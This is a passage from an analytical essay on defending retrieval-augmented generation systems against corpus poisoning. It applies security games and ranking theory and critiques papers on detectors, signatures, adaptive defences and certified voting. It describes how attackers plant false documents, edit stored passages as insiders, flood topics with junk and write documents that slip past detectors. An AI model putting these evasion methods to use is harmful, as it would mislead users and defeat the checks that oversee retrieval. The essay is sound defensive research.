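The algorithm stops when the defender has no patrols left to assign, or when a target is always covered. In the second case, the attacker can always get that target's covered payoff, so further patrols cannot reduce the attacker's payoff.

### A corpus with three topics

Suppose a company's corpus has three topics, and a false answer is worth 10 to an attacker in the first, 6 in the second and 2 in the third. Each week, reviewers have time to read all the new documents in one topic, and they remove any poison they find. The attacker plants documents in one topic, and the designer loses whatever the attacker gains. If the reviewers check topic $t$ with probability $c_t$, the attacker's expected gain from poisoning it is $v_t(1-c_t)$, where $v_t$ is the topic's value to the attacker.

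The algorithm first raises the coverage of the top topic to 0.4, which lowers the attacker's expected gain there from 10 to 6. It then divides the remaining 0.6 between the first two topics so that they stay equally attractive:

$$10(1-c_1)=6(1-c_2),\qquad c_1+c_2=1.$$

The solution is $c_1=0.625$ and $c_2=0.375$, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 3.75 from either of the first two topics. The third topic is worth only 2 even with no review, so the attacker ignores it and it needs no review. The table compares this policy with simpler ones.

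| Policy | Coverage of the topics worth 10, 6 and 2 | Attacker's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equal coverage | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 6.67 |
| Always the top topic | 1, 0, 0 | 6 |
| In proportion to value | 0.556, 0.333, 0.111 | 4.44 |
| Attacker indifferent between the top two | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 3.75 |

Equal coverage does worst because it spends a third of the reviewers' time on a topic that an attacker would not choose. Jain and colleagues criticize it for this reason, and they criticize weighting by value because it ignores how an intelligent attacker will respond.

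This game is zero-sum, so the company can safely publish the probabilities, but it has to hide the weekly draw. An attacker who learned the week's choice in advance would gain 6 when the reviewers were reviewing the top topic and 10 otherwise. The average gain would be 7.5, so a leaked schedule is worse for the company than always reviewing the top topic.

The attacker in the example gets one attempt. An attacker who can submit new poison every week faces a new draw each time, which weakens the policy just as retries weaken a random threshold.

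### What more reviewing buys

Extra review capacity helps less as reviewers have to divide it among more topics. In the table, one unit of capacity is enough to review one topic every week.

| Review capacity | Topics that receive it | Fall in the attacker's gain per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | Top topic | 10 |
| 0.4 to 1.47 | Top two | 3.75 |
| 1.47 to 3 | All three | 1.3 |

The first 0.4 units of inspection budget reduce the attacker's gain by 4, but the last 1.53 units reduce it by only 2, because every further reduction then requires more coverage of all three topics.

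Reviewers also miss some poisoned documents. If they catch only 80% of the poison in a topic they read, the attacker's expected gain from topic $t$ is $v_t(1-0.8c_t)$. With one unit of capacity, the best policy then covers the top topic 69% of the time, and the attacker's gain rises from 3.75 to 4.5. Perfect reviewers with 0.8 units would limit the attacker to the same gain, so at this budget a 20% miss rate is equivalent to losing a fifth of the capacity.

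Reviewers' misses matter more as inspection capacity grows. Even if reviewers read the top topic every week, a fifth of the poison gets through, leaving the attacker an expected payoff of 2. Lowering the expected payoff on the second topic to 2 takes another 0.83 units of capacity, and the third topic needs no inspection because it is worth at most 2. Beyond 1.83 units, only better reviewing can reduce the attacker's expected payoff further, because the top topic is already read every week.

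The attacker can also increase the reviewers' workload by flooding a topic with junk documents. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) notes that the resources needed for inspection in a security game do not grow with the number of attackers. An airport needs the same checkpoint however many people are planning an attack, but document reviewers have more to read when junk is added. If the junk doubles the number of new documents in the top topic, reviewing that topic takes two units instead of one. The best coverage then falls to 45% for the top topic and 9% for the second, and the attacker's gain rises to 5.45. Limiting submissions per account could therefore help as much as hiring reviewers.

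So far the attacker has chosen only one topic. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who can strike several targets at once. Applying this assumption to the corpus considerably changes the best policy.

| Topics the attacker can poison | Best coverage of the topics worth 10, 6 and 2 | Attacker's total gain | Gain if reviewers always check the top topic |
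|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 3.75 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 6.8 | 8 |
| 3 | 1, 0, 0 | 8 | 8 |

An attacker who can poison every topic does not have to guess which ones the reviewers will inspect. Randomizing inspections then has no benefit, and the reviewers should protect the most valuable topic. Poisoned documents are easy to produce, so this case may be more realistic for a public corpus than the single attack that airport models assume.

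A penalty for getting caught reduces the amount of inspection needed to deter attacks. Without one, the reviewers would have to cover all three topics every week to make every attack unprofitable. If the attacker loses 10 when caught, an attack on topic $t$ has no expected profit once the inspection probability $c_t$ reaches $v_t/(v_t+10)$. These thresholds add up to 1.04 across the three topics, so about a third of that capacity is enough. As in the earlier inspection example, the penalty deters only attackers who have something to lose.

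### Choosing the targets

Someone has to estimate the values of 10, 6 and 2. To schedule air marshals, Jain and colleagues would have needed four payoffs for each of 2,571 flights in a week, or 10,284 numbers. They instead asked experts to score attributes of flights, which took 114 numbers regardless of how many flights there were. A retrieval designer could similarly score topics by how many people ask about them, how much harm a false answer would do and how few genuine documents a planted one would have to outrank. The inspection coverage will be wrong if these estimates are wrong.

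Topics are also less separate than airport terminals. An attacker who wants to change an answer about drug doses can file the document under staff training, a topic nobody is reviewing, and the retriever may still select it for the dose question. Treating groups of questions as the targets would be safer. Reviewing a group would then mean checking the new documents the system retrieves for those questions, wherever they are stored.

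The calculation gets harder if the designer places checks along the routes documents take into the corpus, such as a web feed or a shared wiki, because one check can then protect several targets. Lin and colleagues study a network in which the attacker chooses a route to each target and the defender has a limited sensor budget and a limit on false alarms. They prove that finding the best fixed placement is NP-hard even if every sensor is perfect. But on networks small enough to solve exactly, their approximate method for fixed placements came within 3.6% of the optimum on average, and their method for random placements differed from the exact solution by about 0.4%.

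### A proposal for auditing training data

The closest published proposal, *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026), suggests using security games to decide which training data to audit. It focuses on human feedback, in which paid annotators compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the preferred ones. A dishonest annotator can submit false preferences, and the developer has the budget to recheck only some comparisons. The developer would commit to a random auditing policy, and the attacker would respond by choosing which data to corrupt.

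Attackers can learn to stay just below a fixed filter's threshold, so Kim and colleagues want auditors to randomize their checks enough to make them unpredictable. The auditors would focus on examples that strongly influence the model and on annotators who behave unusually.

Kim and colleagues concede that an attacker will rarely know the whole auditing policy. But annotators can partly learn it by noticing whose work gets rechecked. Kim and colleagues therefore call assuming that the attacker observes the policy a "conservative design principle", because a policy that holds up when some of it leaks will probably also hold up when less does.

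The three-topic game supports this argument but also shows a drawback of the cautious policy. The optimal coverage limits any attacker who poisons one topic to a gain of 3.75, whatever that attacker knows. But an ignorant attacker who always poisons the most valuable topic also gains 3.75 under this policy, and would gain nothing if the reviewers always checked that topic. The argument is weaker when the policy works by deterrence, since audits don't deter attackers who haven't noticed them.

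Kim and colleagues report no experiments and name several obstacles. An auditor needs to estimate how much harm each corrupted example would cause, even though the data is noisy and changes over time and annotators may be colluding. It is also unclear how to run random audits that attackers can partly observe. They also say that security games assume a very strong attacker, and ask what can be guaranteed against weaker ones.

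Measuring the effect of a single document should be easier in retrieval than in training. A developer would have to retrain a model without a training example to measure its effect directly, while a retrieval designer can delete a document, ask the question again and compare the answers. This works only for questions the designer thinks to ask, and two planted documents that support the same claim can each look harmless if the designer removes them one at a time.

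### Detection is harder in some collections

The reviewers in the worked example were equally good at every topic. In *Semantic Chameleon*, however, Thornton (2026) found that the same automatic detectors performed very differently on 96,561 Wikipedia articles and on 67,941 questions and answers from a computer security forum. The planted documents gave instructions for attacks such as bypassing a login. The table gives each detector's best F1 score (1 is perfect), which combines the share of planted documents it found with the share of its alarms that were correct.

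| What the detector looks for | Wikipedia | Security forum |
|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Documents far from the average meaning | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Documents that keep appearing together | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Documents retrieved mainly for sensitive questions | 0.632 | 0.171 |

Words like "bypass" and "injection" stand out in an encyclopedia but are ordinary on a security forum. The last detector checks which questions retrieve a document, not how the document is worded, and its results varied least between the two collections. Thornton concludes that a defence tested on general knowledge may not work on a technical corpus.

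He describes these results as exploratory, and they rest on few attacks. His detection rates at fixed false positive rates are all multiples of one sixth, so they could come from as few as six planted documents. Two of his results also conflict. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the rare-word detector found two thirds of the planted documents on the security forum, with 68 false alerts. With six planted documents, that would give an F1 score of about 0.10, but the "best" score in the table is a tenth of that.

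Even a small error rate can quickly use up a review budget. At an error rate of 0.01%, the detector based on sensitive questions raised about 10 false alerts a day on Wikipedia and 7 on the forum, few enough for one person to check. It found two thirds of the planted documents on Wikipedia but only one sixth on the forum.

Suppose a check had the same detection rates in the three-topic corpus, finding one sixth of the poison in the top topic and two thirds in the others. The designer should always use it on the top topic, where the attacker would still expect a payoff of 8.33. Checking the other topics would not help, because the attacker already prefers the top one. Randomizing becomes worthwhile only if the check can find more than 40% of the poison in the top topic, which would bring that topic's value to the attacker below 6. Until then, the money is better spent on a more accurate check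 for the top topic.

### Switching checks on for suspicious questions

A system can also choose which checks to run for each query. *Adaptive Defense Orchestration for RAG* (Pallerla, Bhukya et al., 2026) describes a system that does this in two stages, each using a language model. The first, the Sentinel, estimates risk from signals such as the user's past behaviour and how widely the retrieved documents differ. The second, the Strategist, chooses which of three defences to apply: noise added to retrieval scores to protect private documents, a clustering filter called TrustRAG that removes poisoned documents, and the AV Filter.

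They chose defences selectively because running all three on every question reduced contextual recall by 41–46%. Contextual recall measures how much of the expected answer the retrieved documents support. Nearly all of the loss came from the privacy noise, which is not a defence against poisoning. On Natural Questions, recall was 0.593 with no defence, 0.361 with the noise alone and 0.571 with the other two defences together.

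The next table shows the poisoning results, averaged over the Natural Questions and TriviaQA datasets. In the last five rows, the named model ran both stages.

| Defence | Attack success | Contextual recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0.592 |
| TrustRAG on every question | 0% | 0.594 |
| Chosen by Llama 3 | 0% | 0.429 |
| Chosen by Gemma 3 | 1% | 0.297 |
| Chosen by Mistral | 4% | 0.470 |
| Chosen by GPT-4o | 35% | 0.272 |
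| Chosen by Qwen 3 | 44% | 0.439 |

Leaving TrustRAG on all the time was at least as safe as any adaptive version and preserved more recall. When Qwen 3 controlled the adaptive system, the attack succeeded almost as often as with no defence. The adaptive system also ran defences more often than its design suggests, activating at least one on most questions. Rationing a check makes sense when running it has a large downside, but TrustRAG had almost no effect on recall.

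Many of the Sentinel's signals are also poorly suited to detecting poisoning. A user's trust score and query speed can reveal someone probing for private data. When the corpus is poisoned, however, the user is usually an innocent victim with a normal history, so only the retrieved documents can reveal the attack. An attacker who knew the rules would write documents that keep the Sentinel's signals normal, and Pallerla and colleagues did not test such an attacker.

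Their experiments were small, with 700 documents, 50 attack questions per dataset and a single run of each test. They define a successful attack as the retrieval of at least one planted document, but they do not make clear whether the test figures use that definition or count changed answers. The perfect score for TrustRAG is also puzzling. As they describe it, the filter divides the retrieved documents into two groups and, if one is not coherent enough, keeps the group whose members are more alike. Several planted texts about the same question would often form that group, so the filter would keep them.

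### Limiting who can write

Money spent on inspection could instead go towards keeping attackers out of the corpus. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) adapts a method that software companies use to verify where code came from. Publishers sign their documents with a secret cryptographic key, and the system rejects any document with a missing or forged signature. Checking a signature and the related data takes about 6 milliseconds, so 100,000 documents take about ten minutes. Signing is the greater expense, since the system is intended for government documents and most of these are not yet signed.

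In the three-topic corpus, suppose the company requires signatures for the top topic and outsiders cannot forge them. The reviewers can then divide their time between the other two topics, and an outsider's expected gain falls from 3.75 to 1.5. Adding a second unit of review capacity instead of requiring signatures would reduce the gain slightly more, to 1.3, but the company would have to pay for it every week.

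Patil gives a general bound for attackers who cannot forge signatures. If a share $p$ of the documents have valid signatures, then

$$\text{attack success}\le(1-p)\times\text{attack success without the defence}.$$

This is a poor guide to the worst case because it assumes attacks are spread evenly over the corpus. Suppose the three topics are equally large and the company requires signatures only for the one worth 2. The bound then implies a third fewer successful attacks, but an attacker who targets the most valuable topic is unaffected. The share of documents with signatures matters less than whether an attacker can still add unsigned documents about a valuable question.

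Signatures also don't stop an insider who has a valid key. Patil tested the system with 500 passages and 200 questions, using a simpler method to simulate the signatures. Signature checks alone stopped all the attacks by outsiders. Insiders succeeded 8% of the time, and 11% when they adapted their documents to the defence. Both rates were the same as with no defence. They appear to concern retrieval, since Patil assessed the effect on answers separately, for ten questions.

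To catch insiders, RAGShield also compares new documents with the existing corpus and flags any that seem to contradict trusted documents, lack support from others or are unusual for their topic. With these checks, no attack succeeded and Patil reports no false positives. But the contradiction check flags any new document that is similar but not nearly identical to a trusted one, as most genuine updates are. The checks skip documents that were in the corpus from the start, so if all the genuine passages in the test were of that kind, as the description suggests, the test could not have produced a false positive.

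The same exemption lets an insider edit existing documents. When Patil changed a single number in each of 20 stored passages, such as a date from 1788 to 1789, the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time and RAGShield detected nothing. He suggests storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each document to reveal any later change, and requiring a new signature for every edit.

A company that adopts signatures should therefore keep reviewing the signed topic. ARMOR handles uncertainty about the attacker's type by assigning a probability to each type. Suppose the attacker has a 20% chance of being an insider with a key for the top topic and an 80% chance of being an outsider. The table shows the designer's expected loss with one unit of review capacity.

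| Coverage of the topics worth 10, 6 and 2 | Outsider's gain | Insider's gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625, 0.375, 0 (as before signatures) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 0, 0.75, 0.25 (no review of the signed topic) | 1.5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 0.333, 0.667, 0 (best) | 2 | 6.67 | 2.93 |

The best policy still reviews the signed topic one week in three, even though four attackers in five cannot write there.

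Accepting only trusted publishers also excludes useful documents. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of AI computer security agents, finds that restricting an agent to established sources is often the strongest practical defence. The agent loses little when experts have documented a software flaw thoroughly, as they have Log4Shell, but the only useful information about a flaw disclosed this morning may be on unvetted sites. Retrieving from several sources helps when some of them contradict the poison, but it fails when the attacker has written most of what exists on the subject. A designer could therefore require signatures for settled topics and reserve reviewers' time for topics where new and unfamiliar sources matter most.

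## Ranking rules when authors write for the ranking

Reviews and signatures control which documents stay in the corpus. A ranking rule then determines which of them the model receives, and anyone who knows the rule can write documents that rank well under it. Web authors have long done this to win readers, and researchers have modelled the practice as a publishers' game, in which the search engine commits to a ranking rule and authors then edit their documents to rank higher. The engine is the leader and the authors are the followers, like the designer and the attacker in a poisoning game. But the results carry over only in part, because web authors want readers, while a poisoning attacker wants the model to give false answers.

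### When the most relevant document should not always come first

Most search systems follow the probability ranking principle, which Stephen Robertson set out in 1977. It orders documents by how likely each one is to be relevant to the query. No other order serves users better if the collection is fixed, all users want the same thing, and each document's relevance is independent of the others. A retriever that passes the top-$k$ documents to a language model applies the same idea but ranks by similarity instead of probability.

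Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2017), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting*, proved that the probability ranking principle can be suboptimal once authors respond to it. In their model, an author's payoff is the share of queries for which the author's document ranks first, weighted by how useful the document is to users, so the payoffs add up to the users' total benefit.

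Suppose two authors compete. Two thirds of queries are about topic 1, and the rest are about topic 2. Each author writes about one topic, and the engine breaks ties at random. Each cell lists the first author's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second author: topic 1 | Second author: topic 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First author: topic 1 | 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| First author: topic 2 | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/6, 1/6 |

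If both authors write about topic 1, neither gains by switching, and a third of users find nothing. The total benefit is 2/3, compared with 1 if the authors split the topics. Ben Basat and colleagues compare ranking rules by their "price of anarchy", the best possible total divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. Here it is 1.5. This measure is more cautious than the usual Stackelberg convention of breaking ties in the leader's favour. If each document covers only one topic, no ranking rule can achieve a price of anarchy below 1.5 for this mix of queries.

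A better rule is possible when a document can cover both topics. Suppose a mixed document is worth 0.9 to a reader interested in either topic, while a specialized one is worth 1 to a reader interested in its topic. Under the probability ranking principle, the specialized document always ranks above the mixed one on its own topic. An author facing a topic 1 specialist would therefore earn only $0.9\times\tfrac13=0.3$ from a mixed document, less than the 1/3 from also specializing in topic 1.

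For queries about topic 1, Ben Basat and colleagues instead randomize the order of a mixed document and a topic 1 specialist. If each order is equally likely, the mixed document earns $0.9\times(\tfrac13+\tfrac13)=0.6$ against the specialist. Against another mixed document, a mixed document earns 0.45 and a topic 1 specialist only 1/3. Both authors therefore write mixed documents, which raises the users' total benefit from 0.67 to 0.9.

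The coin flip gives authors a reason to keep writing about topic 2, but it slightly reduces relevance in the short run. If one author has written a specialized document and the other a mixed one, the total benefit is 0.93 with the coin and 0.97 without it. However, no ranking rule helps in this example if a mixed document is worth no more than a third as much as a specialized one.

Randomizing can also help when authors differ in skill. Suppose author A's document would be worth 1 on topic 1 and 0.98 on topic 2, while author B can write only about topic 1, with a value of 0.99. Under the probability ranking principle, A writes about topic 1 and always beats B, so the total benefit is 1. If the engine instead flips a coin between documents of nearly equal quality, A would win topic 1 only half the time, so A moves to topic 2 and the total rises to 1.97. For two authors, Ben Basat and colleagues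 proved that a rule of this kind lowers the worst possible price of anarchy from 2 to at most 1.683.

Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Competitive Search*, give the example of a page that covers a popular subject and also contains information found nowhere else. If the page ranks poorly for the popular subject, its author may delete the unique part to make the page more focused. They report that content became less varied in ranking competitions between students, and that they found signs of the same pattern in old snapshots of the web.

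### Rules that let authors settle

The principle can also leave authors with no stable outcome. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2023), in *The Search for Stability*, represent documents as points in an embedding space. Each author has a preferred document $x_i^0$ and publishes $x_i$, with payoff

$$u_i=r_i-\lambda\,d(x_i,x_i^0),$$

where $r_i$ is the chance of coming first, $d$ is a distance between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ is how much the author dislikes departing from the preferred document.

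Suppose two authors start with the same document, as far as possible from what searchers want, and $\lambda$ is greater than one half. Either author can take first place by moving slightly closer to the query, so the other moves closer still. Eventually one gives up and returns to the original document. The winner, with no close rival, moves back too, and the cycle repeats. Madmon and colleagues proved that this game has no pure Nash equilibrium, so whatever documents the authors choose, at least one of them would want to change theirs alone.

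They studied two alternatives that give less relevant documents some chance of coming first. With $d_i$ as document $i$'s distance from the query, the softmax rule sets

$$r_i=\frac{e^{-\beta d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\beta d_j}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ favours the closest document more strongly. The linear rule sets

$$r_i=\frac1n+a\,(\bar d_{-i}-d_i),\qquad 0<a\le\frac1n,$$

where $n$ is the number of documents and $\bar d_{-i}$ is the average distance of the others. The table shows the immediate loss of relevance when two documents have distances of 0.1 and 0.3, and therefore relevance of 0.9 and 0.7.

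| Ranking rule | Chance that the better document comes first | Average relevance of the first result |
|---|---|---|
| Probability ranking principle | 100% | 0.90 |
| Softmax, $\beta=10$ | 88% | 0.88 |
| Linear, steepest slope | 60% | 0.82 |
| Softmax, $\beta=1$ | 55% | 0.81 |

Madmon and colleagues proved that authors always settle under the linear rule if each change they make improves their payoff by more than some minimum. They found a case in which the softmax rule can lead to endless cycles, but all their softmax simulations settled. Most simulations under the probability ranking principle did not settle. In a typical one, relevance rose almost to its maximum, then collapsed when the authors withdrew. With $\beta$ at 5 or 10, the softmax rule gave users more relevant results in the long run than the principle did, but gave authors lower payoffs.

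These simulations mainly used two authors, and neither rule scales well to a large corpus. Under the linear rule, a perfect document competing with 49 useless ones would come first only 4% of the time. Under the softmax rule with $\beta=10$, ten documents at a distance of 0.1 competing with a million at a distance of 0.9 would together have only a 3% chance of supplying the first result. A retrieval system would therefore need to select a short list before randomizing, and an attacker can write documents to get onto that list.

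Whether authors reach an equilibrium also depends on the game being modelled. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games* (2018) proves that, in a different publishers' game, authors who keep improving their payoffs always reach an equilibrium under the probability ranking principle, while other rules may prevent this. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and colleagues found in *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) that an equilibrium may not exist when each author wants one document to rank first for several queries. Even when one exists, authors who take turns choosing their best response can cycle forever without reaching it.

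Regularization, like randomizing, can make rankings steadier. *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2018) showed that small edits are less likely to change the order when stronger regularization discourages a ranking model from relying heavily on any feature. But a steadier ranking can also keep a planted document at the top once it gets there.

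### Drawing five passages from the top 50

Ranking games usually reward only first place, while a RAG system passes several documents to the model. Suppose an attacker plants the five highest-scoring documents for a question. A fixed top-5 rule then fills the whole context with poison. If the system instead draws five documents at random from the top 50, the expected number of planted passages is $5\times5/50=0.5$, and the chance of drawing at least one is

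$$1-\binom{45}{5}\Big/\binom{50}{5}\approx0.42.$$

The table shows how this changes with the number of planted documents in the top 50.

| Planted documents in the top 50 | Expected number among the five drawn | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 42% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 69% | 5% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 97% | 50% |

The attacker needs 25 documents in the pool to fill half of the context on average. That is a serious obstacle if each document requires a trusted account, but not if the attacker can publish pages automatically.

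The draw applies equally to genuine documents, so the best one appears only 10% of the time, whereas a fixed top-5 rule would always include it when there is no attack. If 25 documents in the pool contain the correct answer, the chance of drawing at least one of them is 97%.

Randomizing therefore suits questions that many sources answer. Suppose poison changes the answer only if it makes up at least three of the five passages, and the system otherwise answers correctly if it has at least one useful passage. If 25 of the 50 documents in the pool are useful, the random draw gives more correct answers than a fixed top 5 when more than about one question in forty is under attack. If only one document is useful, more than about nine questions in ten would have to be under attack. A company's parental leave policy is probably on a single page, so a random draw would be a poor way to protect it.

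A smaller pool has the same problem. Drawing five documents from the top 10 raises the best genuine document's chance of appearing to 50%, but also raises the expected number of planted documents to 2.5. In a pool of any size, each planted document is as likely to appear as the best genuine one. A draw weighted towards higher scores would include the best genuine document more often, but would also favour the attacker's high-scoring documents.

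### Rewarding documents for being different

Search engines can also choose results that differ from one another. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Madmon and colleagues, 2026) analyses two common methods for doing this. xQuAD favours documents that cover aspects of a query, such as an iPhone's price or colour, that higher-ranked results have missed. xMMR penalizes similarity to higher-ranked results. Both methods are deterministic, and document authors in the paper's model know exactly how they work.

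xQuAD can lead every author to write the same document. If users are equally likely to want either of two aspects at opposite ends of the embedding space, each author does best by writing a document midway between the two, whatever the others write. Reinman and colleagues also found a case with three authors and a 75–25 split between the aspects that has no equilibrium.

Under xMMR, a lower-ranked author gains nothing from an exact copy, so the documents in any equilibrium must differ. An equilibrium always exists with two authors but may not exist with three. Reinman and colleagues therefore proposed a rule that fills each position with the document that would add most to the user's benefit there. The rule guarantees an equilibrium, and the version that rewards novelty also guarantees that the documents differ.

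A novelty rule could stop five near-copies of a false passage from filling the context. But if all the genuine documents agree, a passage with a different answer may look like the most novel result. The rule could then help a single planted document, if the embeddings reflect the difference.

### Mechanism design for generative engines

Generative engines are search systems that write an answer and cite their sources. A prominent citation is now about as valuable to authors as a high ranking. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, August 2026) models the resulting contest between a content supplier and a platform. Mechanism design means choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players produce a good outcome.

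In each round, the supplier sees the platform's previous defence and rewrites its documents to attract citations. The platform compares the documents before and after the rewrite, infers what the supplier is doing and updates its defence before answering questions. Xu and colleagues call this a repeated Stackelberg game with "supplier leadership". This reverses the order of the poisoning games above, in which the designer commits first.

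Their analysis explains why penalties alone may fail. If manipulated documents also tend to be useful, penalizing signs of manipulation removes good sources. The platform's best penalty therefore gets weaker as the correlation between quality and manipulation rises, and it is zero above a certain threshold. The platform may then remove little manipulation, and authors may have no incentive to improve their content.

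Their alternative, called VCR, also rewards useful facts. It gives document $i$ the score

$$s_i=M_i\Delta_i-\lambda\min(c_{\max},\,c_n n_i),$$

and places documents with lower scores earlier in the model's context. Here $M_i$ measures how closely the document matches known manipulation patterns, and $\Delta_i$ is the size of the recent edit. The number $n_i$ counts facts that the rewrite makes more prominent and the earlier version supports. Each fact earns a credit of $c_n$ up to the limit $c_{\max}$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward. In one example, a rewritten product page gets credit for stating that earbuds have an 8-hour battery life, but not for calling them "industry-leading".

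Xu and colleagues prove that a small reward increases the benefit to users without reducing the supplier's payoff much. The proof assumes that supported facts are uncorrelated with manipulation, and the measured correlation was close to zero. The result applies to a "local stationary response" in a simplified model, where neither side gains from small changes. It does not establish an equilibrium when suppliers can write whatever they like.

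The experiments used three sets of questions, three small commercial models and five rounds of rewriting. Each question had five candidate documents. The table gives the results for shopping questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in percentage points. Visibility measures how prominently an answer cites the supplier's documents.

| Defence | Reduction in visibility after rewriting | Supplier's visibility compared with no rewriting | Sum |
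|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 2.7 | −2.0 | 0.7 |
| Removing suspicious documents | 50.2 | −50.8 | −0.6 |
| Filtering suspicious phrases | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| VCR | 14.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 |

VCR had the highest sum in all nine combinations of questions and models, by an average of 12.1 points over the best alternative. But the sum is a misleading measure of defence. Let $g_0$ be visibility without rewriting, $g_a$ visibility after rewriting with no defence, and $g_d$ visibility after rewriting with the defence. The sum is

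$$\frac{g_a-g_d}{g_a}+\frac{g_d-g_0}{g_0}=g_d\left(\frac1{g_0}-\frac1{g_a}\right).$$

If rewriting raises visibility, so that $g_a>g_0$, this score increases with $g_d$, so a defence that removes none of the gain scores higher than one that removes some of it against the same attack. The table implies that, without a defence, the rewrites made under VCR would have raised visibility by about 19%, while those made under the other defences would have changed it by about 1% or less. Applying no defence to the VCR rewrites would therefore have scored about 19, more than VCR's 16.6.

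The stronger evidence for VCR is that it seems to encourage slightly better writing. On shopping questions, a language model gave the rewritten documents an average quality score of 0.760 under VCR and 0.724 to 0.741 under the other defences. Answer quality was 0.520 under VCR and 0.506 to 0.515 under the others. VCR's combined score fell when the researchers told the supplier how it worked, but stayed well above that of the prompt warning.

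### From publishers to poisoners

A ranking rule can steer publishers because they will usually write a useful document if it brings them readers. A poisoner wants people to believe a particular falsehood, so a reward for writing something true doesn't appeal to them. Ben Basat and colleagues assume that authors benefit when users do. Kurland and Tennenholtz call that assumption unrealistic even for ordinary publishers, and they leave spam out of their analysis.

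In a variant of the two-topic example, a poisoner replaces one author and writes a false document that looks like a specialized page on topic 1. Under the probability ranking principle, if the honest author also specializes in topic 1, the poisoner comes first for half of those queries. With the coin flip, the honest author does better by covering both topics, and the users' total benefit rises from 0.33 to 0.6. But the poisoner still comes first for half of the topic 1 queries, so the coin flip doesn't make the false document any less attractive to the poisoner.

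VCR has a more basic problem with planted documents. Its penalty depends on the size of a recent edit, which the algorithm sets to zero if it has no earlier version of the document. A newly planted page therefore gets no penalty, however closely it matches known manipulation patterns, and may rank above an honest page whose author has just revised it. The only remaining protection is a general warning in the model's instructions. VCR also checks a page's claims only against its earlier version, so an attacker could publish a false page and later make its false claims more prominent.

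Checking claims against outside pages may not help. Xu and colleagues tested an attacker who created a separate page to support invented claims. When the system checked the claims against that page, it missed a substantial share of them. Xu and colleagues leave checking against trusted outside sources to future work.

The balance between false alarms and missed attacks also changes when the supplier is a poisoner. Xu and colleagues count a supplier's lost visibility as harm, which makes sense for a shop that has improved its product page, but reducing a poisoner's visibility is the purpose of the defence. Removing suspicious documents reduced the supplier's visibility more than VCR did in six of the nine combinations, although removal would also exclude some honest pages.

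Rewards are more promising against people who want to sell something. A company that exaggerates its product's merits might switch to checkable facts if those facts brought in as many customers. Someone promoting a worthless product or impersonating a football player has no such facts to offer.

Honest authors can make poisoning worse by copying documents that rank well. In the competitions that Nachimovsky and colleagues organized, students tended to imitate documents that had previously won. Kurland and Tennenholtz warn that false information can spread this way. Deleting the planted document would then leave the copies in place, and a system that compares its sources could mistake the copies for independent support.

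## Answering from each passage separately and taking a vote

A planted document that ranks well still reaches the model, whatever the ranking rule. The designer can limit the harm by having the model answer from each passage separately and then taking a vote. Each planted passage gets only one vote, however persuasive it is, so the designer can work out the most harm that a given number of them could do, without having to find the attacker's best response.

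### A vote over ten passages

Suppose a system retrieves ten passages and the model answers from each one separately. Six lead it to the right answer, one leads it to a wrong answer, and three don't address the question, so the model abstains. The right answer wins by five votes. An attacker who can rewrite passages does the most damage by turning votes for the right answer into votes for the wrong one, each of which cuts the margin by two. After two such changes the right answer still wins 4–3, but after three it loses 3–4. In general, if the right answer leads by $M$ votes, it still wins after any $m$ passages are corrupted if $M>2m$.

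Counting votes gives an upper bound on the worst case, whereas tests with known attacks give only a lower bound. The upper bound covers every text an attacker could write, since a text affects the result only through its vote. By contrast, MEMSAD's certificate covered only planted entries that were much more relevant than they needed to be. The guarantee depends on reading each passage separately, because if several models voted after reading all ten passages together, one planted passage could change every vote.

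An attacker who can add passages but not rewrite them is sometimes weaker, because new passages push out the lowest-ranked ones and the attacker can't choose which passages rank lowest. If the three abstaining passages rank last, three planted passages replace them and the right answer wins 6–4. If three passages with the right answer rank last, the right answer loses 3–4, as before.

### Counting keywords and adding probabilities

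*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first defence against retrieval poisoning with a certificate for free-form answers. The certificate is a proof that no attack of a stated size can push the quality of an answer below a certain level. Choudhary and colleagues later compared RobustRAG with their AV Filter.

A plain vote works for multiple-choice questions. For open-ended questions, the model may write "Mount Everest" after one passage and "Everest is the highest" after another, and a simple count would treat these as different answers. RobustRAG has two methods for avoiding this problem.

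The keyword method lists the distinct keywords in each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It discards the rare keywords and asks the model to answer the question from the rest, without showing it the passages again. A keyword counts only once per answer, so a planted passage can raise any count by at most one.

The decoding method builds a single answer token by token. The model estimates the probability of each possible next token from each passage separately, and the system adds up each token's estimates. If the top token leads the second by more than a threshold $\eta$, the system uses it. Otherwise it uses the token the model would write without any passages. A planted passage can add at most 1 to a token's total, so $k'$ planted passages cannot displace a token whose lead among the remaining genuine passages is more than $\eta+k'$.

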